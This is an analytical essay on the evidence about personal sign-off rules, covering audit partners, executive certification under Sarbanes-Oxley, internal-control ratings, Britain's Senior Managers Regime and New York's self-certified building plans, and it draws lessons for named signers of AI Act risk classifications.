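A fall in abnormal accruals is some evidence against indiscriminate caution if researchers measure their size regardless of direction, as Cunningham and colleagues did. On that measure, an auditor who makes a client report too little profit can raise the figure as easily as one who lets it report too much. The evidence is only as good as the model used to estimate normal accruals. Lower abnormal accruals together with more qualified reports would fit the theoretical model discussed earlier, in which named partners both gather more evidence and report more conservatively.

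In the American study, the only measure that clearly changed was timely loss recognition, which is a measure of caution. It rises when accounts reflect bad news sooner than good news, typically because someone demands stronger proof of gains than of losses. Investors may welcome that, but a threshold shift would produce the same result, and accounting researchers dispute whether the measure works.

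Abnormal accruals did fall for clients with weak internal controls or a high risk of litigation. That is plausible, because partners have the most to lose with these clients, but the researchers tested 11 characteristics of clients and auditors against several measures, so a few significant results could be due to chance. By contrast, an experiment by Cianci and co-authors (2017), which Dao and colleagues cite, found that partners made more aggressive judgements about write-downs when they were named or had to sign.

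### What a name tells other people

Naming partners could be useful even if none of them works harder, because it shows which audits the same person led. The SEC notice reviews evidence that this information is worth having. In Sweden, Knechel and co-authors found that similar reporting failures recurred among the same partners. In Taiwan, when one of a partner's clients had recently corrected its accounts, the partner's other clients were more likely to have misstated theirs. The link was weaker for experienced partners.

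These patterns do not prove that some partners are worse than others. The accounting scholar William Kinney objected that the Swedish study did not allow for how firms assign partners to clients. If a firm gives its riskiest clients to its best partners, a very good partner could have a string of failures. A signer who handles a company's most difficult AI classifications could have a poor record for the same reason.

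Investors also have to use the information. Cunningham and colleagues cite early evidence that trading did not change noticeably around Form AP filings, even when the filings revealed a new partner.

The PCAOB already uses information about engagement partners to choose which audits to inspect. An AI authority that found one wrongly exempted CV tool could likewise look up the signer's other exemption claims and examine those first. This would improve accuracy by directing later checks to the right files, but the authority would need a searchable name more than a signature.

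### Warnings that a company may fail

When auditors have substantial doubt that a company can stay in business over roughly the next year, they add a warning, called a going-concern opinion, to their report. Researchers can compare these warnings with what later happens to the company, which avoids much of the trouble with proxies. They can count misses, where a company goes bankrupt without a warning, and false alarms, where a company gets a warning and survives. AI risk classifications cannot be checked this way, because no later event settles whether a CV tool, for example, was high-risk.

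Both errors are common. *There's No Place Like Home* summarises earlier research in which only half of bankruptcies followed a warning and only 10% of warned companies filed for bankruptcy within a year. *Are going concern issues disclosed in audit reports* puts the second figure higher, at 16.8%, for 2,921 companies first warned between 1999 and 2015.

The other warnings should not all be counted as mistakes. Substantial doubt does not mean that failure is more likely than not, and a warned company may survive because its owners put in more money. Some false alarms are also acceptable for the sake of catching failures. But auditors have a self-interested reason to warn too often, because a warning makes them less likely to be sued.

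The two percentages have different denominators, which makes them easy to misread. The 50% is a share of failing companies, while the 10% is a share of warnings. To separate a threshold shift from better discrimination, we also need to know how many surviving companies received no warning. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 financially stressed companies fail:

| Illustration | Failing companies warned (of 50) | Surviving companies warned (of 950) | Warnings followed by failure | *d′* |
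|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from the earlier research | 25 | 225 | 10% | 0.72 |
| Threshold shift alone | 30 | about 306 | about 9% | 0.72 |
| Better discrimination | 30 | 170 | 15% | 1.17 |

If only the threshold shifts, auditors catch five more failures but also raise about 80 more false alarms. The share of warnings followed by failure barely changes, so researchers who tracked only that share could easily miss the shift. Researchers who tracked only the bankrupt companies would find 30 warnings instead of 25 in both of the last two rows, and could not tell the two cases apart.

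Going-concern opinions would therefore be a good test of the American naming rule. Cunningham and colleagues left them out, however, because a new accounting standard on how companies disclose doubts about their survival took effect at around the same time as the rule.

### Warnings under greater pressure

Researchers have instead studied how auditors responded to pressure from other sources. In late 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon afterwards, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the regulation of auditors. These events put the whole profession under more pressure but did not require partners to sign their names, so they don't show how auditors respond to signing.

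*Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2005) examined 226 financially stressed companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Auditors were more likely to have warned about these companies after December 2001 than before. *Auditor Conservatism after Enron* (Read and Feldmann, 2010) cites other studies that also found more warnings after Sarbanes-Oxley.

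Similarly, auditors became more likely to warn before a bankruptcy once the financial crisis began, even though regulators and journalists complained that they were not giving warnings. Geiger, Raghunandan and Riccardi found this in *The Global Financial Crisis*, using a sample of companies that failed between 2004 and 2010.

Both bankruptcy studies show fewer misses, but their samples exclude companies that survived, so they cannot show whether false alarms rose. Similarly, an AI authority that inspected only systems rated as not high-risk would not find systems wrongly rated as high-risk. Researchers can check for false alarms by starting with companies in trouble and following all of them, whether or not they fail. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) uses this kind of sample, with 1,871 financially stressed companies from three periods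 between 1992 and 2000.

A US auditing standard, SAS No. 59, made auditors consider in every audit whether the client could stay in business, which is close to the duty to inquire in a sign-off rule. An earlier study, *A Note on Going-Concern Modified Audit Reports and Subsequent Bankruptcies* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 1998), found no significant change in the proportion of companies newly given a going-concern warning that went bankrupt within one or two years. As the illustration shows, that could mean that auditors carried on as before or that they moved their threshold somewhat. The result gives no sign that the duty made their warnings more reliable.

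The most informative study, *An Investigation of Recent Changes in Going Concern Reporting Decisions* (Myers, Schmidt and Wilkins, 2013), counted both missed failures and false alarms, meaning warnings to clients that did not later fail. It compared opinions before and after the scandals, separating the largest accounting firms from the rest. After 2001, the smaller firms missed fewer failures but raised more false alarms, as would be expected if they had lowered their threshold for issuing a warning. The largest firms became more accurate.

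The scandals thus seem to have made some auditors more cautious and others better at their work. The largest firms may have had the specialists and data to investigate doubtful clients more thoroughly, while the easiest way for a small firm to protect itself may have been to warn more often. This would fit the experiment in which accountability helped only auditors who had both knowledge and problem-solving ability. But the large firms may also have dropped clients whose prospects were hard to judge, which would have raised their accuracy without improving their judgement.

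If resources are the explanation, personal sign-off could affect AI providers differently. A company with its own lawyers and engineers might find out what its CV tool does. A start-up whose founder has to sign might simply call the tool high-risk, or stop selling it.

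## What executive certification did to company accounts

Audit partners vouch for accounts that someone else prepared. American law also requires a company's own chief executive and finance chief to certify the accounts, and requires managers to classify the company's financial controls as effective or not. Classifying the controls is probably the closest large-scale parallel to rating one's own AI system, because managers apply a written test to something they run themselves and would much prefer to find it effective.

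### What the officers sign

The SEC imposed the first requirement on 27 June 2002, in response to a run of accounting scandals, when it demanded sworn statements from the top two officers of companies with revenue above $1.2 billion. The *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* let each officer either swear that the company's recent reports were accurate or swear to the facts that would make such a statement incorrect. The second option is useful because it gives an officer who doubts the reports an alternative to vouching for them anyway or refusing to sign.

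A month later Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 302 extended certification to every company that files regular reports with the SEC, and to each quarterly and annual report. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) lists what the officers must certify:

- They have reviewed the report.
- As far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing that would make it misleading.
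- As far as they know, the accounts fairly present the company's finances.
- They are responsible for procedures that bring important information to them, and have evaluated those procedures within the previous 90 days.
- They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the company's controls, and about any fraud involving managers, however small.

Section 906 adds a shorter statement with criminal penalties, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 18*.

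| Requirement | Statement | Knowledge standard | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC order, 2002 | Recent reports are accurate, or the reasons the officer cannot say so | What the officer knows, under oath | None specified, though the usual penalties for false statements presumably applied |
| Section 302 | The list above | What the officer knows | Civil action by the SEC, which can cover negligence as well as intent |
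| Section 906 | The report fully complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances | No qualification in the statement, but only knowing or wilful falsehood is a crime | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison if knowing, or $5 million and 20 years if wilful |

Section 302 has more of the parts of a sign-off rule than the American form that names audit partners: a name, a detailed statement, a duty to inquire and a penalty. The phrase "based on the officer's knowledge" would by itself favour officers who know very little. The duty to set up and evaluate procedures partly corrects this, since an officer who hears nothing may have failed to set up adequate procedures. Under a comparable AI rule, the compliance officer would certify both that the CV tool is exempt, as far as they know, and that engineers and salespeople have to report changes that might affect the exemption.

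### The deadline of 14 August 2002

The SEC's order works as a natural experiment because hundreds of large companies had to certify by the same day. According to the SEC (2002), 691 companies had reports due on 14 August, and the officers of only 16 did not certify them. Harvey Pitt, who chaired the SEC, said that the order had achieved its objectives. But a signing rate of nearly 98% could mean either that almost all the accounts were accurate or that almost everyone signs what they have to sign. The refusals also revealed little new. Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, notes that every company that failed to certify was already in bankruptcy proceedings or had well-publicised accounting problems.

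An event study measures abnormal returns, which are the difference between a company's share return on the day of interest and the return expected from its usual movement with the market. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied 688 companies and found no significant abnormal returns, either for those that certified or for those that did not. Trading volume and price volatility did not change significantly either. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Florida State University (2007).

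Griffin and Lont (2003) disputed this result because many supposed non-certifiers were simply late, the benchmark for normal price movements included days on which a reaction was likely, and some companies had announced earnings on the dates being tested. After allowing for these problems, they found larger price movements than usual when the SEC issued the order, when Congress passed the Act and when companies first certified. However, they measured the size of the movements regardless of direction, and attributed them to uncertainty about what certification would cost. The movements therefore do not necessarily show that investors trusted the accounts more.

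Other studies did find a favourable reaction. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies whose officers certified. Hirtle found the same for bank holding companies, whose accounts are particularly hard for outsiders to judge because banks can change their mix of assets quickly and make many loans to borrowers about whom little is public. The order covered 44 bank holding companies, and all certified on time. Hirtle excluded four that did little ordinary banking and estimated that the other 40 gained between 0.85% and 1% in total from certification. The gains on certification day were statistically significant only for banks that signed at least five days early, perhaps because the first few signatures reassured investors about the rest. Banks whose accounts were harder to judge gained more, and analysts disagreed less about the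 banks' future earnings over the following year.

Hirtle's estimate looks large by a rough calculation. Suppose investors thought that 2.3% of companies, the share that failed to certify, had accounts bad enough to halve their share price. If a signature proved beyond doubt that a company's accounts were sound, it would raise the share price by about 1.2%. The banks gained nearly that much, although a signature proves much less and supervisors were already checking the banks' reports. Some of the gain may have had another cause, or investors may have been unusually worried about banks that summer.

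Share prices measure whether investors believe a statement, not whether it is true. A false certificate will raise the price if investors trust it. A finance chief who corrects an error just before signing makes the accounts more accurate, but the price may not move if nobody suspected the error. Prices also reflect the cost of the rule. Garg, Naiker and Navissi (2012) found that, in industries where investors often sue, companies gained value when the SEC issued the final order releasing them from the requirement. Investors apparently saw certification partly as a lawsuit risk. None of these results shows how many wrong figures the officers found.

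### More cautious accounts

Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, found that companies reported more conservatively after the Act and the SEC's certification requirement, with lower discretionary accruals. These are much the same as the abnormal accruals used in audit research. Lower discretionary accruals mean that managers used their discretion less to raise reported profits, or more to reduce them.

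This is consistent with a threshold shift. An officer who has just sworn to the accounts has more to fear from overstating profits than from understating them, because investors who overpaid will sue. Accounts that had overstated profits would become more accurate, but accounts that were already fair would now understate them. The average does not show which happened more often. Studies also disagree about the average. Wilson, an accounting researcher at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, reports no increase in the quality of earnings, also measured by accruals, at more than 4,000 companies between 2000 and 2005.

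It would be hard to attribute even a clear change to the signatures. The same Act created the PCAOB to oversee auditors, restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, and introduced reports on internal controls. Auditors had also become more cautious after Enron, as their warnings about failing companies showed. Smaller companies, below the SEC's $1.2 billion threshold, did not have to certify until section 302 took effect on 29 August 2002, about two months after the SEC set the threshold. They could serve as a comparison group only for those two months, which is too short a time to compare accounts.

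*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose officers chose to certify their accounts were less likely to inflate their income. The paper suggests that compulsory certification may make the remaining companies more credible. But officers with honest accounts risk the least by signing, so those who volunteered may already have been more honest. Forcing the others to sign would not necessarily make their accounts more honest.

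### Managers classify their own controls

Internal controls are the routines that keep a company's figures right, such as having a second person approve each payment or checking recorded cash against the bank statement every month. Section 404(a) of the Act requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish the result. The most serious kind of defect is a material weakness. Managers who find even one cannot call their controls effective, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

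For researchers, these ratings have an advantage over AI classifications because some of the errors come to light. If a company later restates its accounts and admits that its controls were weak at the time, anyone can look up how it had rated them.

*How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) examines companies that restated their accounts and had identifiable control weaknesses when they published the wrong figures. Only 32.4% reported a material weakness at the time. The rest called their controls effective, and their auditors agreed. The share that reported the weakness fell over time.

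This is large-scale underclassification under a rule that already had named officers, a duty to evaluate and, for most of these companies, an outside auditor. Some managers presumably did not know about the weakness, but the pattern also suggests self-interest. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed money from outside investors or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health or had disclosed problems before, if the auditor had worked harder, or if the auditor or top managers had recently changed. A new finance chief can report a weakness that arose under a predecessor without much embarrassment. By the same reasoning, a new compliance officer might be the best person to review an old AI classification.

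Larger companies and clients of the largest audit firms were less likely to report their weaknesses, so it is unsafe to assume that resources alone produce candour. The result for audit firms is uncertain, though, because auditors also influence which companies restate their accounts.

The 32.4% figure may understate the share of weaknesses reported in time, because a company that reported a weakness early and fixed it might never have needed to restate its accounts, and so would not appear in the sample. The sample also contains no companies with sound controls, so it cannot show how often managers reported a weakness that was not serious. The GAO report cites mixed evidence on this point. A 2019 study linked reported weaknesses to restatements, but a 2024 review by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, concluded that reports of ineffective controls do not predict restatements.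 Some of those reports may have been false alarms, and others may have led managers to fix the problem.

Managers find control weaknesses much more readily in hindsight. GAO examined a sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, and managers cited ineffective controls in 93 of them.

### The cost of admitting a weakness

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found no sign that companies were punished for failing to report weaknesses that later came to light. They followed 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand and 525 had not, although 314 of the 525 admitted one when they restated. Among companies that acknowledged a weakness at some point, 30% did so before restating, which is close to the earlier estimate.

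The companies that had given a warning fared worse. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, a press summary of the research, gives these differences after a restatement:

| Consequence | How much more likely if the company had reported a weakness beforehand |
|---|---|
| Investors file a class action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| The chief executive or finance chief leaves | 15 to 26% |
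| The company changes auditor | 6 to 9% |
| The SEC takes action | About 6% (weaker evidence) |

Rice, Weber and Wu suggest that once a company has published a weakness, its managers can't easily claim later that they didn't know about it. The pattern held even among companies that appeared to have misstated their accounts on purpose. The researchers allowed for the size and length of the misstatement and the fall in the share price, but companies that reported a weakness may still have had worse problems that these measures miss. It is safer to conclude only that companies were not visibly penalized more for failing to report a weakness.

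If admitting a weakness does add to the penalty, even a correct warning can become evidence against the signer. Managers then have a reason not to look for weaknesses, because a manager who finds one must either lie or take the blame. The same could happen with AI. A compliance officer who writes in the file that the search function "might count as ranking" has helped any authority that later decides it does, while a colleague who wrote nothing can plead ignorance. A sign-off rule would need to treat recorded doubts as a defence, or at least as grounds for a lower penalty, so that signers aren't discouraged from recording them.

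Compliance can also protect executives. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore argue that companies subject to the full requirements of section 404 can point to their compliance after a restatement, so they face less pressure to replace their leaders. Companies exempt from those requirements have to show they are serious in another way, such as replacing the chief executive.

### When an auditor checks the rating

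Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test the controls and attest to the managers' assessment. Congress and the SEC have exempted many smaller companies. The exemption covers those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares and "emerging growth companies", which have annual revenue below $1.235 billion and can keep that status for up to five years. Managers at all these companies still have to rate their own controls, but no auditor has to verify their ratings.

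The simplest comparison favours the auditor. Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) found that companies claiming to have effective controls later restated their accounts 46% more often if only their managers had made the assessment. But these were mostly small companies, which have fewer accountants and might restate more often anyway. SEC figures in the GAO report show how much the answer depends on which companies we compare:

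| Type of company | Does an auditor check the controls? | Companies with material restatements per year, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | No | 2.5% |
| Emerging growth | No | 4.0% |
| Mid-sized | Yes | 2.7% |
| Largest | Yes | 1.5% |

The smallest companies restated their accounts slightly less often than mid-sized companies whose auditors checked their controls. Emerging growth companies restated most often, but that may be partly because they are young. More errors may go undiscovered when no one outside the company tests its controls.

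Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that companies exempt from having their ratings verified saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But companies that failed to report their weaknesses also failed to fix them, which reduced their operating performance by an estimated $719 million, nearly twice the savings. Their share prices also stayed too high for a time, by an estimated $935 million in total. We should not simply add this to the lost performance, because the prices would have fallen anyway, and buyers lost roughly what sellers gained from the delay.

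An independent check may be worth paying for even when it is expensive. GAO found a median rise in audit fees of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. One biotechnology company told GAO it expected its fees to double to $1 million.

But auditors who sign off on a company's controls can also get the rating wrong. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to restate their accounts. Auditors had given only 34% of them an adverse opinion on their controls during the misstatement or the year before it. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public. In another study, auditors had reported material weaknesses before only 36 of 127 frauds.

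These numbers give little reason to expect that a second signature will solve the problem. The company pays the auditor who tests its controls, so the auditor shares some of the managers' incentives to overlook a weakness. Still, the balance of evidence favours having an outside auditor over having none. In testimony to a House committee, Cunningham (2025) proposed giving officers' certifications more regulatory weight than auditors' attestations, but the record of management ratings offers little support for this.

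### How often a false certificate is punished

The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, but deterrence also depends on how often executives are punished. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) examined more than two decades of SEC enforcement of section 302 in *Unflexed Muscle*. From 2020 to 2024, the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions accusing chief executives and finance chiefs of breaking the certification rule, compared with 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 and 2024 financial years alone.

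The SEC usually added the certification charge to a fraud case it would have brought anyway. According to *Unflexed Muscle*, the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC has never brought a case solely because an officer certified carelessly, and seems to have brought only one solely because an officer knowingly certified something false. It has settled many certification charges based on negligence, but alongside other claims. Most of the accused ran small companies. Steinberg and Steinberg describe enforcement against leaders of companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest US companies, as "nearly nonexistent".

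Suppose the officers of 100 companies a year wrongly certify accounts with serious errors. With fewer than five enforcement actions a year, each chief executive would have less than a 5% chance of being charged. Posner reports that the former chief executive of Kiromic, a biotechnology company, was recently fined $125,000, and its finance chief $20,000. With a $125,000 fine, a chief executive's expected penalty would be less than $6,250. The pressured officer in the earlier calculation also faced a 5% chance of discovery, and signed whatever the company preferred.

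That understates the deterrent, because officers also fear fraud charges, lawsuits and damage to their careers. The University of Arkansas' *Chief Financial Officers of Earnings-Restatement Firms Experience Higher Turnover, Study Finds* describes research showing that finance chiefs whose companies restated their accounts were penalised in the labour market. The same research found little evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley had changed how often they lost their jobs, so much of this pressure existed before anyone had to certify.

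Private lawsuits add less risk than executives feared. To win a securities fraud case, investors must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or was extremely reckless. *SOX 302 Certifications*, a 2007 review by the lawyer Zito, describes two federal appeals courts rejecting the argument that a false certificate alone shows this. One of the courts reasoned that otherwise every accounting mistake would count as fraud. A certificate helps the investors' case only if glaring irregularities or other "red flags" gave the signer reason to suspect a problem. An officer who honestly didn't know of the error and saw no warning signs therefore still has a fairly good defence.

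The SEC has occasionally brought charges over rubber-stamping. *SEC Cracks Down with a SOX Internal Control Case* (2014) describes charges against a chief executive and a former finance chief who stated in a report on internal controls that the chief executive had taken part in the assessment, which the SEC alleged was untrue. A false claim about what the signer did is easier to prove than a false opinion about whether controls were effective. A legislator could therefore require AI signers to state which tests they ran and whom they interviewed, as well as the category they chose.

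Under section 304, chief executives and finance chiefs may have to return bonuses and profits from selling company shares if misconduct leads the company to restate its accounts. This penalty does not depend on their signature, and in *SEC v. Jensen* a federal appeals court held that it applies even if the misconduct was someone else's. The rule gives officers a reason to prevent errors they would not otherwise have known about, though perhaps also a reason not to admit them.

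Enforcement also changes with the government. The law firm Jones Day (2026) counted 19 SEC cases on financial reporting and disclosure in the 2025 financial year before the new administration arrived, and seven in the rest of the year. It cautioned that such drops are common when administrations change and may be temporary. Even if this one is temporary, an officer who signs today cannot know how readily the authority will bring a case when an error comes to light several years later.

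### Signatures further down the company

Because a chief executive cannot personally check thousands of transactions, many companies ask subordinates to sign as well, a practice called sub-certification. A divisional manager certifies the division's figures to a superior, who certifies a larger set to the finance chief. The law does not require this. Zito attributes the practice to lawyers, accountants and consultants, and observed in 2007 that the forms were getting longer and more complicated every year.

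Sub-certification could give executives useful information, because the people who know whether a sale was genuine usually work far below the officers who sign for it, and a request for a signature gives them an occasion to speak up. It could also yield no useful information, because managers who want to keep their jobs may sign whatever form they are given, and the executive may collect the signatures mainly to show that someone else was responsible.

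The healthcare company Tenet is a case of the second kind. The SEC alleged that its executives exploited a loophole in Medicare payments for very sick patients to meet earnings targets, and did not tell investors how much the company depended on it. Gross revenue rose 118% while costs rose 16.5%. When an outside analyst worked out what was happening, the shares lost about half their value, or $11.3 billion. All the executives the SEC charged had signed sub-certifications. They also had bonuses tied partly to earnings, and had prepared the misleading reports themselves. Tenet paid a $10 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

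Zito concludes that the certificates and sub-certificates did nothing to prevent the alleged scheme. That is fair, but one failure is not enough to judge how often sub-certification works, because errors that divisional managers report and fix never become court cases. Nobody seems to have measured this. The most informative figures would be how often subordinates refuse to sign or add an exception, and how often the accounts change as a result. Executives learn very little from thousands of sub-certificates if none contains an exception.

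Subordinates also face less legal risk. Zito found no case in which the SEC had treated an inaccurate sub-certificate as a breach of section 302, which binds only the top officers. Zito also did not expect executives to escape responsibility simply by showing that they had relied on their subordinates' signatures.

Having staff sign for the facts they know may suit AI classification better than accounting, because the relevant facts are fewer and different people know them. An engineer could sign a statement about whether the CV tool scores applicants, a sales manager could sign one about what the company has promised customers, and the compliance officer would then apply the law. This would work best if each person answered plain questions about things they know, such as "Does the tool put applicants in order?", which is hard to answer wrongly in good faith. An engineer would need to understand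 Annex III to judge a statement like "I am aware of no matter that would affect the system's classification", and a busy one will sign it without trying to.

### Britain's senior managers

The United Kingdom took a different approach with its Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry. It grew out of frustration that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis because committees had made so many of the decisions. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start, and each has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

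The manager therefore does not vouch for any particular figure or rating. Of the parts of a sign-off rule, the regime has the name, the duty and the penalty but not the statement. The regulator also has to prove that the manager's steps were unreasonable. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that their steps were reasonable, but dropped the plan before the regime began.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because firms were telling their own supervisor whether its rules worked, and the evaluation had no comparison group. The evaluation also did not measure whether managers made fewer mistakes.

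Penalties have been rare in Britain too, but one is relevant to signers who rely on other people's assurances. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank obtained enough assurance that its main IT supplier was ready to run the system. A regulator applying the same standard to AI would ask whether the compliance officer had tested the product team's account of the CV tool, even if the officer had signed nothing.

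In July 2025 the Treasury and the financial regulators proposed to reduce the regime's administrative burden, which the Treasury wanted to halve over time. They planned the first rule changes for 2026. The Treasury proposed to require advance approval for fewer roles and to remove from the statute the requirement that firms certify every year that certain less senior employees are fit for their jobs. The regulators could then replace that requirement with more flexible rules. The proposals kept the senior managers' duty to take reasonable steps, so named managers would still be accountable for the same failures.

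## What audits of engineers' and architects' sealed plans found

Engineers and architects vouch for their own plans, and a city can check those plans against the building code within weeks. When executives rate their own controls wrongly, outsiders usually find out only if the accounts later need correcting. New York City has let engineers and architects certify their own plans since 1995 and has audited some of them, so its records show actual faults rather than proxy measures such as abnormal accruals.

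### What an engineer attests

An engineer's or architect's seal is a stamp with their name and licence number. By putting it on a drawing, they take responsibility for the design and represent that they prepared it or directed the people who did. American licensing law calls this responsible charge. They may leave calculations and drafting to others, but they must control the work closely enough to make the important decisions, so looking over a finished drawing and stamping it is not enough. By that standard, a compliance officer could not sign for the CV tool after only reading the product team's file on it, but probably could after deciding what to test and questioning the engineers along the way.

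Under New York's Professional Certification programme, a state-licensed engineer or architect can also certify that the plans comply with the building code, the zoning rules and other applicable laws. The certificate replaces the full examination city staff would otherwise do before issuing a permit. Accepting a certified plan has the same legal force as approving it after a full examination, under the New York City Administrative Code's *Less than full examination of applications for construction and related document approval*. The certifier normally remains responsible for the design until the city signs off the finished project, according to the New York City Department of Buildings' *Buildings Bulletin 2025-005* (2025).

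The AI Act's exemption works in a similar way, since a provider that claims the exemption avoids the high-risk duties without prior approval. But New York's programme also identifies the individual who made the claim. It has every part of a sign-off rule: a named signer, a strong statement, a duty to have directed the work, personal penalties and later checks. If personal sign-off makes statements accurate, we might expect the statements in this programme to be accurate.

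### Faults in four plans out of ten, or more

New York City's comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, has examined the programme repeatedly. The *Audit Report on the Internal Audit Review of Professionally Certified Building Applications* (2003) covers the fiscal year to June 2001. The buildings department's own auditors found errors in 2,124 certified applications, 59% of those they checked. They found 638 serious problems, which should have led the department to give the applicant ten days to respond or lose the permit.

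The comptroller's staff then checked 73 applications and found errors in 49 (67%), including serious ones in 21. With such a small sample, the gap between 59% and 67% could be chance. More worryingly, the department's auditors had already checked 25 of these applications and missed problems in 14, including serious ones in six. In one case, the architect had not shown whether the building had two ways out.

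The 2008 figure was much higher. The department objected to 727 of the 869 certified plans it checked, or 84%, according to Insurance Journal, which cited the *New York Post*.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings's Audit* (2011) cites a city figure that 20.1% of applications audited in fiscal 2010 had problems substantial enough for a notice warning that the permit may be revoked. The report gives no total for lesser faults, but the comptroller's staff found that in 19 (38%) of 50 randomly sampled audits, the applicant had to meet the auditor to resolve objections.

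The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings' Controls* (2016) covers July 2014 to November 2015. City auditors checked 1,786 certified applications and found issues in 747 (42%).

| Period and checker | Plans checked | How they were chosen | Any fault | Serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2001, city | About 3,600 | By officials' judgement in most boroughs | 59% | About 18% |
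| Fiscal 2001, comptroller | 73 | At random within each borough | 67% | 29% |
| 2008, city | 869 | Not reported | 84% | Not reported |
| Fiscal 2010, city | 6,687 | Random audits mixed with zoning and special reviews | Not reported | 20.1% |
| July 2014 to November 2015, city | 1,786 | At random | 42% | About 1.7% |

In the first two rows, a serious fault is one that called for a ten-day notice. In the last two, it is one that actually led to a revocation notice or, in the final row, a stop-work order.

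### How serious the faults were

These percentages include both trivial and dangerous faults. The issues that city auditors raised in 2014 and 2015 included an unrealistic cost estimate, an unreadable flood map and a missing plan for keeping tenants safe while the stairs were out of use. A bad cost estimate mostly affects the permit fee, but the missing safety plan could lead to deaths.

The auditors disagreed about which faults were serious. In 2001, an examiner in Queens treated missing building plans as serious, while one on Staten Island called the same omission minor. Staten Island examiners treated errors in fire ratings as major, while Queens examiners treated them as minor. The New York City Comptroller recommended a citywide standard, but the department refused to adopt one and relied on training instead. An AI authority whose inspectors disagreed like this could report very different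 error rates for the same set of CV tools.

In the 2016 report, 68% of the sampled audits had found problems, a figure that results from how the comptroller's staff chose the sample. They picked 25 audits at random from those the city had passed and 25 from those in which it had found issues. They then added all 29 of the remaining cases that had led to a revocation notice or a stop-work order. The staff therefore chose 54 of the 79 audits because those audits had found problems.

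The department said that most of the objections were minor, and it seems to have been right, at least by its own standard for sending a warning. On the report's figures, only 30 of the 1,786 audits (1.7%) ended in a revocation notice or stop-work order. The comptroller disputed the department's claim because these made up 58% of the notices in the same sample and are not responses to minor faults. But the sample included every such case, so it made them look more common than they were.

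That standard may have changed over time. The share of audits leading to a warning was 20.1% in fiscal 2010 and about 1.7% in 2014 and 2015. It then ranged from 29% to 44% over the four years before 2022, according to The Real Deal's *Buildings Department audits plunge as agency closes loophole* (2022). Architects and engineers can hardly have improved more than tenfold in five years and then become far worse than before. More likely, the department changed how readily it sent warnings, or the figures count different notices. (The Real Deal describes threats to the professional's right to self-certify, while the comptroller's reports describe threats to the permit.)

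### How the city chose the plans

In fiscal 2001, only the Manhattan office claimed to choose applications at random. Officials elsewhere considered factors such as the project's complexity and the applicant's record, but did not document their reasons. On Staten Island they audited 72 of one applicant's 84 filings. In the Bronx they never audited a professional who had submitted more than 15% of the borough's certified applications. The 59% could therefore be higher or lower than the true rate, though the comptroller's random sample suggests it was not very far off.

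The 84% from 2008 is harder to interpret. If about 60% of certified plans had errors, the department would almost never object to 727 plans in a random sample of 869. Either plans had become much worse, or the department was targeting plans it already suspected or objecting to smaller faults. Targeting is plausible because the department was under pressure after several construction accidents and was building cases against repeat offenders. The 84% is therefore not a reliable error rate for self-certified plans.

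Later audits were designed to be random, but the department completed only about half of those required. Officials told the comptroller in 2011 that auditors might skip assigned audits when they had too much other work. If they tended to skip complicated projects, which take longest to check, the completed audits would make certified plans look better than they were.

The 42% from 2014 and 2015 is probably the best estimate of how often auditors found something wrong, and is close to the 38% in the comptroller's sample from fiscal 2010. It may still be too low, since the auditors missed so much in 2001. The comptroller could not repeat that test in 2016 because nobody on the audit team was a licensed engineer or architect.

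### No comparison with ordinary plans

New York's audits covered only certified plans, so even an accurate failure rate would not measure the effect of personal sign-off. Measuring that effect would also require knowing how many faults similar plans contain without sign-off.

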